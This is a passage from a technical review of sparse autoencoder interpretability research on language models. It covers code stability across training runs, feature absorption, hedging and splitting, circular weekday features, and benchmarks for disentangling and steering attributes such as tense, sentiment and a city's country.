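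Similar directions don't guarantee similar codes. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a dictionary in which two different pairs of directions span the same plane. For example, one pair could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The point (1, 1) is then one unit of each direction in the first pair, or about 0.75 of each in the second. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, so counting active latents doesn't favor either. For any continuous encoder that uses this dictionary, another encoder reconstructs equally well but, with a minor exception, activates different latents on some inputs. The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs have them.

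A restricted isometry condition would exclude such dictionaries by requiring sparse codes to keep roughly their length when decoded. Checking it directly is infeasible because there are more than $10^{96}$ ways to choose 40 latents from 4,096. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for latents that are active on some observed input or pair of inputs, and call this the approximate restricted isometry property.

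Under this condition, they prove that two SAEs must nearly agree if both reconstruct the data accurately enough and the features occur in varied combinations. In the proof, the latents active on an input span a flat patch of the embedding space, and two accurate SAEs must use nearly the same patches. If some sentences activate past tense and formality and others activate past tense and positive sentiment, their patches are two planes that meet in a line. This line is the direction for past tense, and both SAEs must contain it.

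The argument requires that, for each latent, some pair of inputs shares only that latent, so it fails for two attributes that always occur together. While checking the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about how much the latents' values vary was too weak and replaced it.

Current SAEs are far from meeting the theorem's accuracy requirement. With 40 active latents and inputs of length 1, the theorem's conditions imply a reconstruction error of at most about 0.007 on every input. The ordinary TopK SAE in the paper's language-model experiments had a mean squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to an error of about 0.41. The theorem helps explain what could make SAEs stable, but it doesn't guarantee stability for any SAE in use.

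### Training the same autoencoder twice

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, while Song and colleagues argued that the directions of TopK SAEs are fairly stable. Nelson and colleagues say these findings can both be right, because the directions may be similar while the latents that fire on a given input differ.

To measure both kinds of stability, they trained SAEs from different seeds and paired the latents with the most similar directions. They also computed the overlap of the codes, which is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. For an ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, a small language model, paired directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but the overlap was only 0.40. With 40 active latents per input, an overlap of 0.40 means the two runs had about 23 active latents in common.

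Nelson and colleagues tested three changes. The first lets latents be negative and keeps the 40 with the largest absolute values, so an SAE no longer needs separate latents for opposite directions. The second, which gives what they call the identifiable SAE, adds a penalty on overlap between directions likely to be active together. For a set $S$ of latents with unit directions $d_i$, the quantity that the penalty reduces is

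$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\neq j}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2$$

During training, $S$ contains the 80 latents with the largest scores on an input, twice as many as will be active. The ordinary SAE had 0.18 and the penalised one had 0.11, compared with about 0.10 for random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions. The last change replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises the code five times.

The table shows the overlap between runs on Pythia, on the image model DINOv2, and on artificial data made from 4,096 random directions.

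| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

On artificial data, all three changes together give almost perfect agreement. The results on real activations are much less consistent. On Pythia, the whole gain comes from allowing negative values, and the overlap penalty reduces it. On DINOv2, the penalty helps a little and negative values make almost no difference. The five-step encoder is less stable than the ordinary SAE on both models.

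No single version of Nelson and colleagues' SAE achieves both lower reconstruction error and better stability on real activations, although their summary credits the SAEs with both. On Pythia, the penalised SAE is more stable than the ordinary one but has a slightly higher squared error (0.179 against 0.166). The five-step version has the lowest error, 0.148, and the least stable codes. Choosing by reconstruction error alone would therefore select the least stable SAE, much as it failed to identify good models in the 2019 study.

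The penalty did improve the dictionary itself. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with a step-by-step search for the best sparse code, adding the penalty raised the overlap on Pythia from 0.40 to 0.47. The penalty didn't help when the SAE used its own encoder, and they suspect that training difficulties are the main remaining obstacle.

Runs that learn different codes can't all be correct, but agreement doesn't prove that a code is correct. For example, when two uniform sources are always active and the code has two signed coordinates, minimising the L1 norm leads every run to the same wrong, rotated axes. On Pythia, the more stable SAEs were no better at matching labelled concepts. A classifier that used a few latents was 90.6–90.9% accurate for all four versions. The ordinary TopK SAE did best on a test that removes a misleading correlation from a classifier by zeroing latents,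 scoring 0.38 against 0.35 for the penalised SAE and 0.29 for the five-step one. Nelson and colleagues suggest that this test may favour ordinary TopK because zero clearly means "absent" in a code without negative values.

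## First letters and weekdays as attributes that single latents miss

The first letter of a word is useful for testing single latents because the correct label is always clear. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used it in *A is for Absorption* to study Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. Each prompt gave a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They recorded the model's activation at that new word. For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest.

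For each letter, they then picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's, across a large published collection of SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. No SAE's latents performed as well as the probe. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the chosen latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words that start with the letter. In SAEs with many active latents, the chosen latents caught more of these words but also fired on wrong ones.

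### A latent with exceptions

In one SAE, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, so it must fire on at least 68% of them. But it doesn't fire on "short", which the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 would have.

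To check that the model uses this information, Chanin and colleagues zeroed one latent at a time and measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing it had no significant effect. They call this feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific latent represents the general attribute in its place.

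Their absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. A case counts only if none of the letter's main latents activates at all and one other latent has by far the largest effect, so the rate is probably an underestimate. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including ones they trained on two other language models. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents.

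Absorption can make edits unreliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model would name by zeroing one letter's latent and activating another's. The edit worked completely for some words and not at all for others, as expected if the zeroed latent was already inactive on some of them.

### Why sparsity rewards the exceptions

Suppose that starting with S adds (1, 0) to the embedding and being the word "short" adds (0, 1). Other words that start with S are at (1, 0), and "short" is at (1, 1). One code has a separate latent for each feature. In the absorbed code, the latent for "short" also represents starting with S, so its decoder direction is (0.71, 0.71). The latent for starting with S has encoder weights (1, −1), so its activation is 1 for other S words and 0 for "short".

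| Word | Code | General latent | Specific latent | Active latents (L0) | Sum of latents (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other S word | separate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other S word | absorbed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "short" | separate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "short" | absorbed | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both codes reconstruct every word exactly, but the absorbed code has a lower sparsity penalty and therefore a lower total loss. If 20% of inputs are other S words and 5% are "short", absorption lowers the mean L1 norm from 0.30 to 0.27.

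Training can also get there in small steps. Let the general latent's encoder weights be $(1, -\delta)$ and the specific latent's decoder direction be $(\delta, 1)$, scaled to length 1. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and the L1 norm for "short" is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

The norm falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises, so every step towards absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the length of the decoder directions isn't fixed, so the norm falls to 1.

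Unlike attributes that always occur together, "starts with S" and "is the word 'short'" could be told apart from the data, which contain many other S words. Removing the L1 penalty doesn't prevent absorption, because absorption also leaves a TopK SAE with one more active latent for reconstructing something else.

The specific feature doesn't have to imply the general one every time. In one toy model, the specific feature occurred without the general one in 5% of cases. When both were present, the general latent still fired, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

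### Splitting in wider SAEs

Absorption requires a spare latent for the specific case, and a wider SAE has more spare latents. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of different widths on a small language model of children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

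Feature splitting spreads one attribute over several latents. If every specific case gets its own latent, the general latent can disappear. Suppose the only punctuation marks are commas, periods and question marks. A code with one latent for punctuation and one for each mark has four latents, two of which are active at each mark. Three latents that each combine "punctuation" with one mark can represent the same information with only one active. No single latent then represents punctuation in general, although the three decoder directions still share that component and have pairwise cosines of 0.5.

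Splitting does little harm when the pieces are easy to find. One SAE on Gemma split "starts with L" into a latent for capital L and another for lower-case l. A classifier using two latents had an F1 score about 0.08 higher than one using the best single latent, and each further latent added less than 0.01. A completeness score, which rewards having one latent per attribute, would still penalize this split. Absorption is harder to repair, because the missing cases can be scattered over many latents for individual words. Grouping latents also has limits for nested concepts, because Zhang and colleagues' convex-hull condition can prevent any group from separating a specific concept from the rest of the general one.

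Much of the extra width goes into such refinements. Bussmann and colleagues cite a study that doubled the number of latents and found that only a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts similar to those in the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

### Mixing in narrow SAEs

A narrower SAE has fewer spare latents, but it mixes features for a different reason. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied an SAE with a single latent for two features. Take the S example again, with a share $p_1$ of inputs at (1, 0) and a share $p_2$ at (1, 1). If the latent uses the direction $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ for both encoding and decoding, and there are no biases, the mean squared error is

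$$p_1\sin^2\theta + p_2\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

which is lowest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_2}{p_1}$$

A latent purely for "starts with S" has $\theta = 0$, which is optimal only if the two features never occur together. With $p_1$ = 0.20 and $p_2$ = 0.05, the best angle is 13 degrees and the direction is (0.97, 0.23). The error falls from 0.050 to 0.038, but the latent now points partly along "short". Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on data with these proportions, and the specific feature's share of the latent was about a quarter of the general one's, close to the 0.24 the formula gives.

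Reconstruction error causes this effect, called feature hedging, whereas the sparsity penalty causes absorption. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't remove hedging here, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same inputs as a pure one would.

Hedging also affects features that are correlated without one implying the other. When two features tended to occur together, the single latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. When they tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the other feature regardless of the penalty. Adding a second latent fixed both cases, but for nested features it only replaces hedging with absorption, so neither width gives a correct latent for "starts with S".

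To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent contains part of a feature that now gets its own latent, it should lose that part. They therefore measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement within a space spanned by 64 random directions. In one example, a new latent for web page style sheets took over a component of an older latent for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link them.

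Measured hedging was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was above zero at every width up to 65,536. The decline with width is more convincing evidence of hedging than the positive scores at large widths. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and any random drift in the old ones may favour those directions. Random directions don't favour them, so subtracting the score for random directions could leave a positive result even without hedging.

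### Too few or too many active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few of them can be active at once. Suppose tense and sentiment have perpendicular directions and each has its own latent, but only one latent can be active per sentence. For a sentence with both attributes, latents that point in the correct directions leave a squared error of 1. Tilting each latent's direction 13 degrees towards the other reduces this to 0.55 and adds an error of 0.05 for sentences with one attribute. The tilt lowers the average error unless sentences with one attribute are more than about eight times as common as those with both.

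In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found the same effect in artificial data with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an average of 11 active latents recovered all the features, but one with an average of 5 mixed correlated features in every latent. The second SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which in this case would favor the SAE with mixed features over the correct one.

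With 18 active latents, the SAE also mixed features, though many latents were still correct. Too much sparsity was harder to undo than too little. An SAE that started training with 20 active latents and ended with 11 found the right features, but one that started with 2 never fully recovered.

Nobody knows how many features are active in a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the mean absolute cosine between decoder directions as a guide, because it was lowest at the correct number in the artificial data. A low value did not prove separation for the E5 sentence embeddings, but the measure is more useful for comparing SAEs of the same width on the same activations, since chance overlap is then the same for all of them. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the mean cosine rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active. Classifiers restricted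 to a few latents also worked best, averaged over more than 100 tasks, when the SAE had about 200 active latents. Many published SAEs have fewer than 100.

In the first-letter study, the best number of active latents was lower. The cleanest latents came from SAEs with 25–50 active latents in the first half of Gemma and 50–100 in the second. The gap may exist because the two studies measure different things. The first-letter score is for one latent, whereas in at least one of the later tests the classifier could combine 16, so it could do well even if no single latent matched the attribute. The best number also differed between letters, and rare ones such as Z did best at the sparsest setting. Any single setting for the whole SAE is therefore a compromise, and making the SAE wider or sparser does not steadily bring it closer to one latent per attribute.

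### Nested SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE to prevent absorption. They choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of increasing sizes and add up the reconstruction errors for all of them:

$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \|x-\hat{x}_m\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the first group and the latent for "short" is not. For "short", at (1, 1), the first group has a squared error of 1 if the S latent fires and 2 if it does not. With the penalty weight of 0.1 from the earlier worked example, absorption reduces the penalty by much less than the 1 it adds to the error, so it no longer lowers the total loss.

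In a toy model with nested features, the general latents in an ordinary SAE did not fire when a specific feature was present, while those in a Matryoshka SAE kept firing. However, the Matryoshka SAE's code is less efficient. In a comparison by Kubaty and colleagues, a Matryoshka SAE needed about twice as many non-zero entries as a BatchTopK SAE for the same reconstruction quality.

The first group of latents is in effect a narrow SAE, so it hedges. Chanin and colleagues observed that hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder weights and absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel. They weighted the first group's error by $\beta$. In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, $\beta$ = 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. When the specific features instead occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the general feature's cases, no single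 weight suited all three. The best compromise, 0.17, still left slight absorption of the rarest feature and slight hedging with the most common.

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with nested groups of 128 to 32,768 latents, ten times for each setting. SAEs that gave each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs at classifying with single latents and at disabling a classifier for one class without harming those for other classes. In a similar test, which removes a misleading correlation, heavier weights on the inner groups worked better, and the team couldn't fully explain the disagreement. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee that separate training runs find the same features.

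### Weekdays on a circle

Some attributes don't correspond to a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Its main example is the day of the week, which forms a circle in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

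Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). The dot product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. This direction can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, and no single direction preserves the circular order. Two perpendicular directions would give each day's exact position, but ReLU latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs four latents to cover both axes, and their activations have a mean L1 norm of 1.27. With one latent per day, only one of the seven is active at a time and the L1 norm is 1, so the sparsity penalty is lower when the SAE splits the circle into days.

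Each of the seven latents is easy to name, but only the angles between their decoder directions show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. Steering with one of these latents also moves the embedding off the circle. Adding Tuesday's direction to Monday's embedding gives (1.62, 0.78), which points halfway between the two days but is 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that this is one reason why steering with single latents often works badly.

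Engels and colleagues recovered the circle by grouping latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. They then tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. Moving its activation to another day's place on the circle, with the rest of the activation set to its average, changed the answers almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that word. GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

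They also found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day slightly towards its neighbours, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44–60 degrees apart, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size off the circle, in the direction that separates late from early times, changed it by one to two hours.

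Seven separate latents therefore describe weekdays better than the circle suggests. They can even represent uncertainty fairly well. When a prompt was less definite about the day, the activation mostly stayed in line with one of the days and moved towards the centre of the circle, which a single latent could represent by firing more weakly.

Colour and temperature vary continuously, so any division into latents is more arbitrary. Seven evenly spaced latents could start at any angle on a continuous circle and reconstruct it equally well, so two training runs could produce different but equally valid codes. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of known curved shapes and found that the SAEs captured each shape with a compact group of latents only at an intermediate sparsity of about four active latents. With fewer active latents, unrelated groups shared the pieces of a shape,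 and with many more, the latents became redundant. The researchers could still recover the shapes afterwards by grouping latents according to which fired together and which excluded each other. In real models, the similarity of the latents' directions alone was not always enough to find such groups.

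## Testing separation on sentences with four labelled attributes

Tests on first letters or weekdays cover one attribute at a time, so they can't show whether changing that attribute leaves others unchanged. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a dataset in which every sentence has labels for four attributes: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). They used a grammar with random choices to generate 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled active, present, positive and science.

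The attributes are independent by default. To correlate two values, such as science and positive sentiment, Mueller and colleagues included more training sentences that had both. The values stayed uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a latent that had merged them would score badly.

They trained several types of SAE on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, including a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, a TopK SAE with 128 active latents, and SpADE, which activates latents according to distance instead of dot products. They also trained a sparse shift autoencoder, which encodes the difference between two sentences, on each model's last layer. They compared these with an untrained SAE, the models' own coordinates, public SAEs trained on ordinary text, and a labelled linear probe for each attribute value. The ReLU SAEs were barely sparse, with 41–50% of their latents active, so their results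 are weak evidence about sparse codes.

### Scores for separation

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well single latents match the labels. For each value $z_j$, such as past tense, Mueller and colleagues picked the latent $\hat f_j$ that correlated most strongly with the label in the training data. They then computed the correlation $\rho$ on the test sentences and averaged over the $n$ values, giving each of the four attributes equal weight:

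$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\rho(\hat f_j, z_j)$$

A low MCC doesn't reveal whether the latents mix attributes or the attributes are scattered over many latents. Four further scores separate these cases. A classifier trained on the whole code gives the importance $R_{ij}$ of latent $i$ for predicting attribute $j$, scaled so that the importances for each attribute sum to 1. Dividing by the latent's total importance gives $P_{ij}$, the share that goes to attribute $j$. With $K$ attributes and $m$ latents, disentanglement and completeness are

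$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_{i} R_{ij}\log_m R_{ij}$$

A latent's disentanglement is 1 if it helps predict only one attribute and 0 if it is equally important for all four. If a latent has an importance of 0.06 for tense, 0.02 for sentiment and none for the other two attributes, its shares are 75% and 25% and its score is 0.59. An attribute's completeness is 1 if only one latent helps predict it. Completeness falls slowly as more latents share the attribute, because the logarithm in its formula has the number of latents as its base. In a code of 5,000 latents, an attribute spread evenly over ten of them scores 0.73, and one spread evenly over 1,000 scores 0.19.

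Informativeness is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the whole code. Explicitness is 1 minus the normalised area under the curve of that classifier's loss against its capacity, so it is high when a small classifier does as well as a large one.

### Pure latents and scattered attributes

Every type of SAE scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but relatively low on completeness, so most latents tracked one attribute, but each attribute was spread over many latents. To estimate how many, Mueller and colleagues trained classifiers that could use only a limited number of latents. For most SAE types, accuracy levelled off at about ten latents, where it was close to the accuracy of a probe on the full embedding. For the ReLU SAEs, accuracy was still rising at 50 latents.

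The artificial sentences may explain both results. The grammar usually has more than ten words for each slot. A latent for "dragon" would fire only in fantasy sentences, so it would score high on disentanglement, but it would miss every fantasy sentence without that word.

The labelled probes had a much higher MCC than any SAE until the correlation between the two attribute values reached about 0.9. Mueller and colleagues conclude that anyone who knows in advance which attributes they want should use labels. The comparison favours the probes, because each probe combines all the coordinates of an embedding while the SAE must represent the value with one latent. Among the SAEs, the TopK and shift versions did best overall. The public SAEs did about as well without having been trained on these sentences, and they were far better at identifying past tense.

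### What paired data adds

The shift autoencoder was the least affected by correlations. It comes from Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. If embeddings are weighted sums of attribute directions, the difference between the embeddings of two texts is

$$\delta^z = A_V\,\delta^c_V$$

where $\delta^c_V$ lists how much each attribute changed and the columns of $A_V$ are the directions of the attributes that can change. Everything the two texts have in common cancels out.

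Differences between sentences can be sparse even when the attributes themselves are not. In the earlier example, tense and sentiment placed sentences at the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1). An L1 penalty on the two signed coordinates of these sentences is lower on axes rotated by 45 degrees. When the penalty is applied to the differences between randomly paired sentences, it is lower on the true axes, with a mean of 2 compared with 2.12 on the rotated ones, because half the pairs differ in exactly one attribute.

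Joshi and colleagues prove that the sparsest exact code recovers the attribute changes, up to order and scale, under several conditions. One is that no two attributes always change together. Another is that the number of attributes that change doesn't exceed the number of embedding dimensions, so the theorem doesn't cover overcomplete codes.

In the four-attribute study, the shift autoencoder's MCC stayed level even when the two values were perfectly correlated. Mueller and colleagues say the theory predicts this, but the theorem excludes cases where two values always change together, as perfectly correlated values do. The stable score at perfect correlation therefore needs another explanation.

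In Joshi and colleagues' own tests, the shift autoencoder helped most with correlated attributes. On Gemma-2-2B, with word pairs that each differed in one of two correlated attributes, it had an MCC of 0.90, compared with 0.58 for a public SAE, 0.55 for a TopK SAE and 0.77 for a labelled probe. When only the language of a word varied, its lead over the public SAE shrank to 0.05. On four existing datasets about truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal and gender in biographies, it beat the public SAE by 0.01–0.08 but scored 0.02–0.29 below the probe.

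### Steering one value at a time

Editing a latent that responds to only one attribute may still change others. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the latent that correlated best with each attribute value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back to the decoded output so that any change in the model came from the edit alone. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every attribute value changed, where a probability $p$ has log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

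Let $S_{ij}$ be the effect on value $j$ of steering the latent for value $i$. Independence and selectivity are then

$$\text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j\neq i}|S_{ji}|}, \qquad \text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j\neq i}|S_{ij}|}$$

Independence is high when few other latents affect a value, and selectivity is high when a latent affects few other values. Both measures leave out other values of the same attribute, since steering towards past tense should make present tense less likely. If steering the past-tense latent raises the log-odds of past tense by 2 and changes the log-odds of each of the nine values of the other attributes by 0.5, the latent's selectivity is 2/(9 × 0.5) = 0.44.

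The table gives the averages for SAEs trained with a weak or a strong correlation between science and positive sentiment.

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
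| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

All the averages are below 1, so the side effects typically add up to more than the intended effect. Each sum covers eight other values on average, so a selectivity of 0.84 means a typical side effect is about 15% as large as the intended effect, while 0.29 means about 43%. These scores somewhat overstate the side effects, because an unwanted shift in tense counts twice, once for past and once for present. A few latents did much better than average, with selectivity up to 1.29.

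The shift autoencoder, which was trained on paired data, steered less selectively than the TopK SAE in all four comparisons, although the difference in layers may have contributed. Mueller and colleagues reported steering scores only for autoencoders, so the results don't show whether steering along a dense direction would have had fewer side effects.

The sentences are artificial, and the study covers only four attributes, each with fixed categories. Mueller and colleagues chose this simple setting because it allows exact labels. The results can show that steering fails even when the attributes are few and well defined, but not how often it would fail with the far more varied text that SAEs are usually trained on.

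### Effects that add up can still be mixed

Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. They call two latents disjoint if these match:

$$\Delta_{12}(z) = \Delta_1(z) + \Delta_2(z)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the log-odds of value $z$. Predictions from the separate effects matched the combined effects with an $R^2$ of 0.98–1.00 for every SAE in the table.

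This is consistent with the low selectivity, because the effects of two latents can add exactly even when each latent changes both attributes. Suppose one latent raises past tense by 2 and positive sentiment by 1, while another raises past tense by 0.5 and positive sentiment by 2. Steering both latents together then raises past tense by 2.5 and positive sentiment by 3.

Additivity says more about the layers after the edit than about the latents. If a probe with weights $w$ reads the edited embedding directly, adding the vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ changes its output by

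$$w\cdot(v_1+v_2) = w\cdot v_1 + w\cdot v_2$$

This holds for any two vectors, including random or heavily overlapping ones. The shift autoencoders edit the same layer that the probes read, so their effects add almost by construction. For the other SAEs, an $R^2$ near 1 suggests that the layers between the edit and the probe respond almost linearly to these edits. Mueller and colleagues take the result as evidence that the latents use separate subspaces, but overlapping directions would also pass the test.

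### Latents that detect and latents that control

Steering may work poorly because the latents that detect an attribute in the input aren't the ones that affect the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both roles on Gemma-2 models. They applied the model's output layer directly to each latent's decoder direction and listed the 20 tokens this promoted most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they strongly activated the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the highest-ranked token on the list became.

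Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. For example, a latent in layer 8 that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When it was steered strongly, the model repeated "school". A latent in layer 22 for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

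Arad and colleagues then removed latents with low output scores and tested the rest on AxBench, a steering benchmark that combines scores for the intended concept, fluency and following instructions. They report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores AxBench's creators had published, but compared with their own unfiltered runs, the score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. The filtered averages also appear to leave out concepts whose latents failed the filter, which may make the task easier. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

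Choosing latents by their effect on the output doesn't solve the selectivity problem. Mueller and colleagues repeated their steering test with latents chosen by gradients, which estimate each latent's effect on the probe for the target value. The intended effects became much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. This method picks latents with large effects on the target and ignores their side effects.

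Steering only one of the latents that share an attribute may also be part of the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking latents by their statistical scores alone is suboptimal. Latents whose directions are similar to a probe's tend to steer about equally well, so also steering the other latents that share the attribute could help.

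### Changing a city's country but not its language

The RAVEL benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests separation on facts that a language model has learned. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. A city, for example, has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

To test the latents for "continent", an experimenter gives the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces those latents' values with the ones from "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now answer "Asia". After the same replacement, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is the share of prompts on which the target attribute changes as intended, and the Iso score is the share on which the other attributes stay the same, averaged over those attributes. The overall score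 is

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

Huang and colleagues compared an SAE of 16,384 latents with several other methods on Llama2-7B. They used labels to choose the SAE's latents but not to train it. One of the other methods, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a subspace by training on replacements that should change the target attribute. Its multi-task version is also trained to keep the other attributes unchanged.

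| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

By the formula, an edit that did nothing would score about 50% on prompts the model answers correctly, because its Cause score would be 0 and its Iso score 100%. The SAE's 48.6% is therefore a poor result. Reconstruction error may have lowered it, since Huang and colleagues warn that a large error makes the edited activation less faithful to the model.

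Even with supervision, multi-task DAS couldn't separate country from language or latitude from longitude, although it could separate language from continent. Changing a city's country arguably should change its language, so part of this failure may reflect how the model organises related facts.

Other comparisons of SAEs with supervised methods gave mixed results. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested how well methods locate the variables a model uses for tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. DAS did best, and SAE latents were no better than the model's own neurons. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, got better results from SAEs on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They labelled both names and their order, and computed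 a direction for each value by subtracting GPT-2 Small's overall average activation from its average for that value. Some SAEs trained on these sentences could edit the attributes about as well as the labelled directions. Training on one narrow task probably helped, because the attributes that matter for the task account for much of the variation in the data.

### Newer scores on RAVEL

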